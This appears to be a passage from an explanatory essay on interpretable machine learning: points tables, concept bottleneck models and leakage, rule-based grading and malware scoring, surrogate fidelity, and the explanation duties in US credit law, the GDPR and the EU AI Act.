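The man can add up the points himself. Without the low blood pressure he would have 4 points and be "urgent", so a copying error in that reading could have changed the outcome. Without either the clammy skin or the chest pressure he would still have 5, so neither was necessary on its own, but without both he would have only 3. Shapley values can't show whether two findings can replace each other, but here anyone can work it out from the points and the threshold. The family's worry isn't in the table, so it doesn't affect the score.

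The table is faithful because it is the calculation, not a description of it. The patient still has to trust that the hospital uses the table it publishes and enters the right facts. The table also doesn't show whether low blood pressure deserves 3 points, which is a medical question.

### The case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should build models people can understand, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. A model that people can follow is its own explanation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be perfectly faithful to the model, because if it were, it would be identical to the model and nobody would need the original.

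That argument works against simplified copies of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out an accurate statement about one decision, such as that deleting the sentence about the family leaves the triage model's answer unchanged.

People have written points tables by hand for about a century. Rudin cites a 1928 table for predicting parole violations that gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Its openness didn't make it fair, though it did let readers see what to object to. Software can now choose the points from data by minimising:

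- average prediction error + λ × number of items in the table

Each item's points must be a whole number, for example between −10 and 10. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter table. When the error is the share of wrong predictions, a λ of 0.01 means that an extra item must reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. A learned list of three rules also predicts rearrest. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A 22-year-old with two earlier offences can see that the list would have predicted no arrest if they were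 24.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes, which Rudin says are common in COMPAS forms. If staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 5 percent of forms with five entries.

### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that a model people can understand need not be less accurate. When data are limited, many different models usually reach nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Simple models can also help developers find errors in their data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

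Additive models extend the points table by giving each factor a curve instead of a fixed number of points. A blood pressure of 68 could add more points than a blood pressure of 88, and the score would still be the sum of the points from each factor. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin reports that models people could understand performed as well as opaque ones, and that an additive model won a prize.

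Other comparisons do find that interpretable models perform worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. *RegScore* (2025), which builds points tables for estimating medical measurements, reports that its tables predict less accurately than the best opaque model. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that found a limited performance penalty for simpler models, but another that found no direct trade-off between interpretability and performance in policy settings.

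The loss of accuracy therefore seems to be small in many cases but not always zero, and a developer can measure it by building both an interpretable model and an opaque one. Whether even a small loss is acceptable depends on the decision. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing opaque models should at least have to report how well simpler methods do.

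Simple models can need explaining too, as *No silver bullet* argues. The paper also points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an "interpretable" model. The triage table, for example, is simple, but a list of the man's three scoring findings might suggest that all three were needed, when low blood pressure and either of the other two would have been enough.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data that are already meaningful measurements. A triage note is free text, and an x-ray is a grid of pixels, so something has to turn them into findings before anyone can add up points.

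### Letting a network fill in the table

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network converts the input into scores for named concepts. A second part calculates the answer from those scores alone, so the answer has to depend on them. By contrast, training a language model to keep certain words readable in its activations doesn't guarantee that its answer depends on those words.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three different ways and compared the results with those of a standard network that ignores the concepts.

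| Training | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Second part learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Second part learns from the network's concept scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both parts learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays. On the birds, it raised the error rate by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the increase was smallest when training could adjust the concepts to suit the final answer.

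A person can also correct a concept and rerun the decision. Suppose a network fills in the triage table for a 70-year-old with clammy skin and marks "chest pressure" as present. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, or "immediate". A nurse notices that the note mentions chest pressure only in the patient's father, so she changes that entry to absent. The total falls to 3, or "urgent". When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above the standard network's.

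They also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task. It misidentified only 16.2 percent of the birds, but correcting one of its predicted concepts would not change its answer, because it doesn't use those predictions to identify the bird.

These corrections show how the answer depends on the concept scores, but not how the network arrived at those scores. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled as having black wings if most crows are. A network could therefore do well by recognising the crow first and then listing the usual features of crows, whereas a reader would assume that it identified the features first. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts such models learn don't correspond to anything meaningful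 in the input, though it relies on explanation methods that have their own problems.

### When a concept score carries something else

Concept scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they can carry extra information. Suppose the network gives "low blood pressure" a score of 0.95 when the note also mentions a worried family and 0.85 when it doesn't. A nurse would read both as "yes". But the second part could learn to treat the difference as a sign of urgency, and the mention of the family would then affect the decision through the blood pressure score. Researchers call this leakage. A probe for restaurant service that also responds to the food has a similar problem, but here the extra information can change the decision.

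*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the right answer. A model that used only the concepts should have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was high when the scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but it dropped to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing, when the researchers rounded each score to yes or no.

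*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage using entropy, *H*, here the uncertainty about the answer:

- leakage = *H*(answer, given the yes-or-no concepts) − *H*(answer, given those concepts and the scores)

If the yes-or-no concepts leave two answers equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the exact scores then determine the answer, the uncertainty falls to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit.

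High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male, and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. Leakage doesn't make the final answers worse, so ordinary tests can miss it. The paper tests for it using the concepts least correlated with the answer. It trains two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true values of those concepts and one from the model's scores for them. If the second does much better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

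Rounding is the simplest remedy, but a network can still leak information by giving a false "yes". *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) traces leakage to lists of concepts that leave out something the decision needs. If a hospital's list had no entry for seizures, for example, training would reward a network for putting that information in its answers about other concepts. The paper's method combines yes-or-no concepts with a hierarchy of concepts that the model learns from labelled examples.

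*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against removing leakage. Leakage may well improve predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. But a nurse who corrects "low blood pressure" needs that entry to mean only blood pressure.

### Grading answers by their statements

Language models make it possible to fill in a table from free text without labelling thousands of examples. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, use one in AnalyticScore, a system for grading short exam answers. It works in three phases:

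1. A language model reads many students' answers and extracts up to 15 statements that they contain.
2. For each new answer, a language model marks every statement as fully present, partly present or absent.
3. A formula adds a learned weight for each mark and compares the total with learned thresholds.

One exam question asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. Suppose a full statement that pandas and koalas eat mainly one plant has a weight of 1.4, a partial one has a weight of 0.5, and a full statement about what pythons eat has a weight of 0.9. An answer needs a total of 0.8 for one mark and 2.0 for two. A student with a partial first statement and a full second one gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, or one mark. If a teacher decides the first statement is full, the total becomes 2.3 and the student gets two marks.

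Kim and colleagues measured agreement with human graders on ten questions, using a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. AnalyticScore averaged 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best opaque model and 0.88 between two human graders. On questions about literature, AnalyticScore trailed the best opaque model by a wider margin of 0.09.

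Seven people also marked statements in a sample of answers. The language models agreed well with them on statements that were fully present or absent, but often poorly on those that were partly present. On science questions, people marked an estimated 3.7 percent of statements as partly present, while one of the models marked 12.6 percent. A student near a threshold could gain or lose a mark because of how partly present statements are marked.

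The language model writes out its reasoning before each mark, but AnalyticScore discards this text by design, so a teacher can't find out from the system why it marked a statement as partly present. The teacher can still read the student's answer and judge whether the mark is correct, which is usually enough to decide the grade.

### Scoring malware with a fixed rule

The malware tool *MARS* divides the work in a similar way. Its rule adds up points for the language model's claims, each of which has one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5:

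- points for a claim = category weight × severity multiplier

Suppose the model outputs the claims that a program calls suspicious system functions (weight 2.2, severity 4), that it may restart itself automatically (weight 2.0, severity 3) and that it has a trusted signature (weight −1.5, severity 3). The multipliers are 1.25 for severity 4 and 1 for severity 3, so the score is 2.75 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 3.25. With the language model GLM-5.2, scores from 3.025 up to 6.05 mean "suspicious". If the model had assigned the first claim a severity of 3, the score would have been 2.7 and the verdict "benign". An analyst can work out with a calculator that this change alters the verdict, but the rule doesn't show why the model assigned a severity of 4.

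The paper compared this method with asking the same language models for a verdict directly. On 1,195 programs, the direct verdicts were more accurate with all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. These figures may be weak evidence of how well either method analyses a program's behaviour, because a simple classifier that used only surface facts, such as file size and processor type, did slightly better on Windows programs than the direct verdicts did on average.

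The rule gives people a record they can recalculate. The paper reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 based on claims from two models that were no longer available. It also applied a different rule to the same claims, and the two rules agreed on only 49.5 percent of the verdicts. Anyone who reads a MARS score therefore needs to know which rule produced it.

Making the claims again is less reliable. In a test with three models and 59 programs, 50 to 86 percent of programs received the same verdict in all ten runs, depending on the model and type of program. Direct verdicts also varied between runs, with 63 to 93 percent of programs receiving the same verdict every time.

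An analyst can replay the rule perfectly and still not know how the language model produced the claims. The model might recognise a program as malware from its name and then write claims to fit that conclusion. The score would still follow from the claims, but the claims would be a rationalisation. An analyst could test this by removing the name from the evidence and asking the model for the claims again. The accuracy of the claims is also unknown, because no experts checked them in the study.

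### Copying a model to explain it

A developer who already has an opaque model may not want to rebuild it. A common alternative is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque model's outputs. How closely it imitates them is called its fidelity. Unlike the visible items in a points table or concept bottleneck, a surrogate's items don't determine the actual decision, which still comes from the opaque model.

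In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) built surrogates for six essay-scoring models based on DeBERTa, a transformer. Each of three writing tasks had one model that scored expression and another that scored conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. The surrogates used 61 measurable features of the essays, such as sentence length and vocabulary.

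Surrogate models that added up six broad groups of features reproduced only 33 to 57 percent of the variation in DeBERTa's scores. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, reproduced 81 to 95 percent on essays not used to train them. But each forest had 100 trees, too many for a person to follow, so Hemenway and Wolfe summarised it with Shapley values, which attribute the forest's approximation of DeBERTa's score to its input features.

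The most important feature in all six surrogates was a measure of how connected and developed the essay was. Features that matched the marking criteria accounted for 90 to 95 percent of the importance among the 15 leading features for expression, but only 12 to 18 percent for conventions. The scoring model may reward well-developed essays when it should be judging grammar. The 61 features may also measure grammar badly, or the researcher who matched features to criteria may have missed some links. Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't tell from their results which of these explanations apply, and that a surrogate doesn't show the original model's internal reasoning.

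A surrogate can match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a triage model chooses "immediate" whenever blood pressure is very low and uses nothing else. Of 100 patients with very low blood pressure, 98 have a worried family mentioned in their notes, and of 100 other patients, 2 do. A surrogate that uses only the mention of a worried family would match the model on 196 of the 200 patients, a fidelity of 98 percent, but its explanation would be false for all 200.

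Rudin makes the same objection to an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have used race to imitate a system that used only age and criminal history. Rudin argues only that the simple model couldn't show whether COMPAS depended on race, and doesn't claim to know that it didn't.

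High fidelity still matters, because a surrogate that imitates a model badly is poor evidence about it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* describes a programming error, found while the method was being developed, that had reversed the direction of every LIME explanation and made the resulting predictions worse than always guessing the average. The paper also found that predictions built from explanations came close to those of the opaque model, and it treats this as a reason to use an opaque model with explanations. But it compares outputs, so the result doesn't show that the explanations name the factors the model used.

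Changing the input can reveal differences between a model and the surrogate that copies it. Deleting the mention of the worried family from the notes would change the surrogate's answer but not the triage model's. A developer could also add grammatical mistakes to an essay, without changing its length or argument, and see whether DeBERTa's score for conventions falls.

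## What does the law require when a score decides against someone?

A lender can often choose between a points table and an opaque model, but in the United States and the European Union the law requires it to explain a refusal. Credit is a good test case because US law explicitly distinguishes a low score from a reason for refusal.

### A low score is not a reason

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain an adverse action, such as refusing a loan. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either give specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. It isn't enough to cite internal policies or to write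 that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score on the creditor's credit scoring system".

The notice has to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The regulation has no formula for finding them, but the official comments, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, set some limits:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The comments give "age of automobile" as an example.
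- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

A lender therefore can't replace an odd-looking reason with one that sounds more sensible. The rule requires the stated reason to be faithful, even if it seems implausible.

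The reasons for a credit score are also different from the reasons for a refusal. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. Under the official comments, disclosing those factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B. The lender may have refused the loan for a reason outside the credit score, such as the applicant's income.

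The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a model letter for lenders that use scoring systems, includes a sentence explaining that the application didn't score enough points, but a letter with only that sentence would break the rule.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on credit refusals based on complex algorithms, and another in 2023 on the proper use of its sample forms. Shanklin and colleagues cite both to support the view that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons, however complex the model is. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

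The withdrawal didn't change the underlying duty. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB withdrew 67 documents together because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and it didn't question the content of any of them in its notice. Shanklin and colleagues add that the statute and the official comments on reasons stayed in force. A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned practices that look neutral but have discriminatory results. The rule left the notification requirements and the ban on deliberate discrimination in place.

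### From Shapley values to a letter

With a points table, a lender can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average. This is harder when the effect of one factor depends on another. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a solution, which Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe. It uses a version of Shapley values called Baseline Shapley:

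1. The lender chooses an approved profile as the reference.
2. It calculates the model's log-odds of default for the applicant and for the reference, and takes the difference.
3. It changes the reference into the applicant one factor at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the log-odds.
4. It puts the factors with the largest averages on the notice.

Suppose a model uses only credit history and debt, and the lender refuses anyone with log-odds above −1.

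| Credit history | Debt | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | −3.0 |
| Applicant | Reference | −2.0 |
| Reference | Applicant | −2.5 |
| Applicant | Applicant | 0 |

The applicant's credit history adds 1.0 if it enters first and 2.5 if it enters second. Debt adds 0.5 or 2.0.

- credit history = (1.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75
- debt = (0.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.25

The two contributions add up to 3.0, the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference's. If the notice could list only one reason, it would be credit history.

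Nair and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated credit card data with ten predictors, which they combine into five groups. The model refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25 percent. The reference profile has a probability of 1.6 percent. The table shows the contributions for two refused applicants, with their shares of the gap in brackets.

| Group of factors | Applicant with a 29.4% risk | Applicant with an 85.8% risk |
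|---|---|---|
| Time since first credit product | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |

The first applicant's notice would list a short credit history and recent inquiries as the reasons. The second applicant's would list past-due accounts and a short credit history.

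How the predictors are grouped affects which reasons appear in the notice. The model has three measures of past-due debt. When Nair and colleagues scored all ten predictors individually, two of these measures ranked above credit history for the second applicant, so a notice with two reasons would have listed the same problem twice.

Grouping inputs can also make a reason vaguer. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat credit limit, balance and the share of credit in use as one block, since changing one alone would create an impossible record. They point out that a large contribution from this block doesn't show whether the notice should name a high balance or a low limit.

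### What the case study supports

Shanklin and colleagues use the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application, as a case study in choosing a faithfulness test. They rewrite the method's ranking of possible notices as such a test. They ask whether the purpose of a notice justifies two of the choices behind the test: the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together.

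They conclude that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved, and is meant to show applicants where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official comments also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a much safer profile.

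The first applicant in the table had log-odds of −0.88 and would have been approved if they had fallen by 0.22, to the cutoff of −1.10 (a 25 percent risk). But the contributions explain the much larger gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference, which was at −4.12. Fewer recent inquiries would probably have been enough for approval, but the applicant couldn't tell that from a notice that listed credit history first.

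The legal case for using a reference near the cutoff is weaker than the practical case. The other example in the official comments compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, so a lender can comply without using a reference near the cutoff.

The main reason for a refusal can depend on the comparison group, even when the applicant and the model stay the same and everyone in the group only just passed. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the refusal. Revolving credit contributed most when the applicant was compared with people who had only just passed but had more similar payment histories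 and used 27 percent of their credit on average.

When factors act together, Shanklin and colleagues see arguments on both sides of the bank's choice and leave the question open. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the log-odds by 4 only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Contribution under the bank's method | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
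|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But if the record of credit use was wrong, correcting it would help this applicant more than correcting either of those, and the applicant wouldn't know from the notice to check it.

Dividing a joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would miss a penalty that either of two factors can trigger, just as deleting one word at a time missed "seizing" and "unresponsive" in the triage note. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement, but they ask lenders who use the bank's ranking to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what an applicant learns.

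The conflict is less serious in a notice with four reasons, which would include every factor in this example, but real models often have more than four. A lender could reduce the risk by also testing changes to each factor alone, and then to plausible pairs, before it sends the letter. If one of those changes would have led to approval, the applicant has a strong interest in knowing it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

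The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

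The duty to explain can fall on the company that calculates the score as well as the one that refuses the customer. In an earlier case, from 2023, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible so that she can understand and contest the decision. A complex mathematical formula wouldn't satisfy this requirement, nor would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

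That suggestion resembles an intervention. In the example with credit history and debt, the lender could tell the applicant that, with the reference's level of debt, the log-odds would have been −2 and the application would have passed. This claim is easy to understand, and faithful if the lender got the figure by running the model. But it covers only one change, so the applicant wouldn't learn that a longer credit history would also have been enough.

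A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see. The Court also held that national law can't set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include credit scoring and emergency patient triage, so the right could cover the man with chest pressure if he had to wait because of a model's output.

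The person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The GDPR provision mainly concerns fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also applies when an employee makes the decision using the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

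Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year have left its starting date less clear. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems classified as high-risk, and if the amendments postponed that classification too, it has no systems to cover until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, people can count on the right only from that date.

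### Faithful to the model or useful to the person?

All of these rules require some faithfulness, but they differ in how much help the person gets.

| Rule | Accuracy about the decision | Usefulness to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, with no principal reason left out | The reasons must be specific but needn't explain how or why a factor mattered |
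| GDPR, as the Court interprets it | The explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied | It must be concise and clear enough to help the person contest the decision |
| Article 86 | The explanation must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements | It must be clear and meaningful |

A US notice that reads only "length of credit history" may therefore satisfy Regulation B but would probably not give enough detail for the GDPR. Nair and colleagues' full table of contributions might be accurate but too hard for most applicants to understand. None of the rules sets a numerical test of faithfulness, so a lender has to choose one and defend it.

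Nair and colleagues also recommend constraining a credit model so that, for example, more past-due accounts never lower the predicted risk. This changes the model itself so that its reasons are easier to defend to an applicant. A lender that edited the reasons without changing the model would violate the accuracy requirement.

An applicant can check whether the facts behind a stated reason are correct, but not whether the model relied on them. Regulation B doesn't require the notice to include each factor's contribution to the score or the reference profile used to calculate it. Including them would at least show the applicant which comparison the lender made.

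US notices are meant partly to deter discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 1976 Senate report for the argument that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. That deterrent is weak if a lender can name a harmless factor and nobody outside the company can show that it made little difference to the decision.

A regulator, court or independent auditor could test a notice if they had the version of the model that made the decision, the applicant's record and the reference. They would reproduce the score, then replace each named factor with its reference value, then do the same for the factors the notice left out. The EU procedure for trade secrets lets an authority or court obtain the disputed information, but someone would still have to run the formula on the applicant's data to test the explanation.
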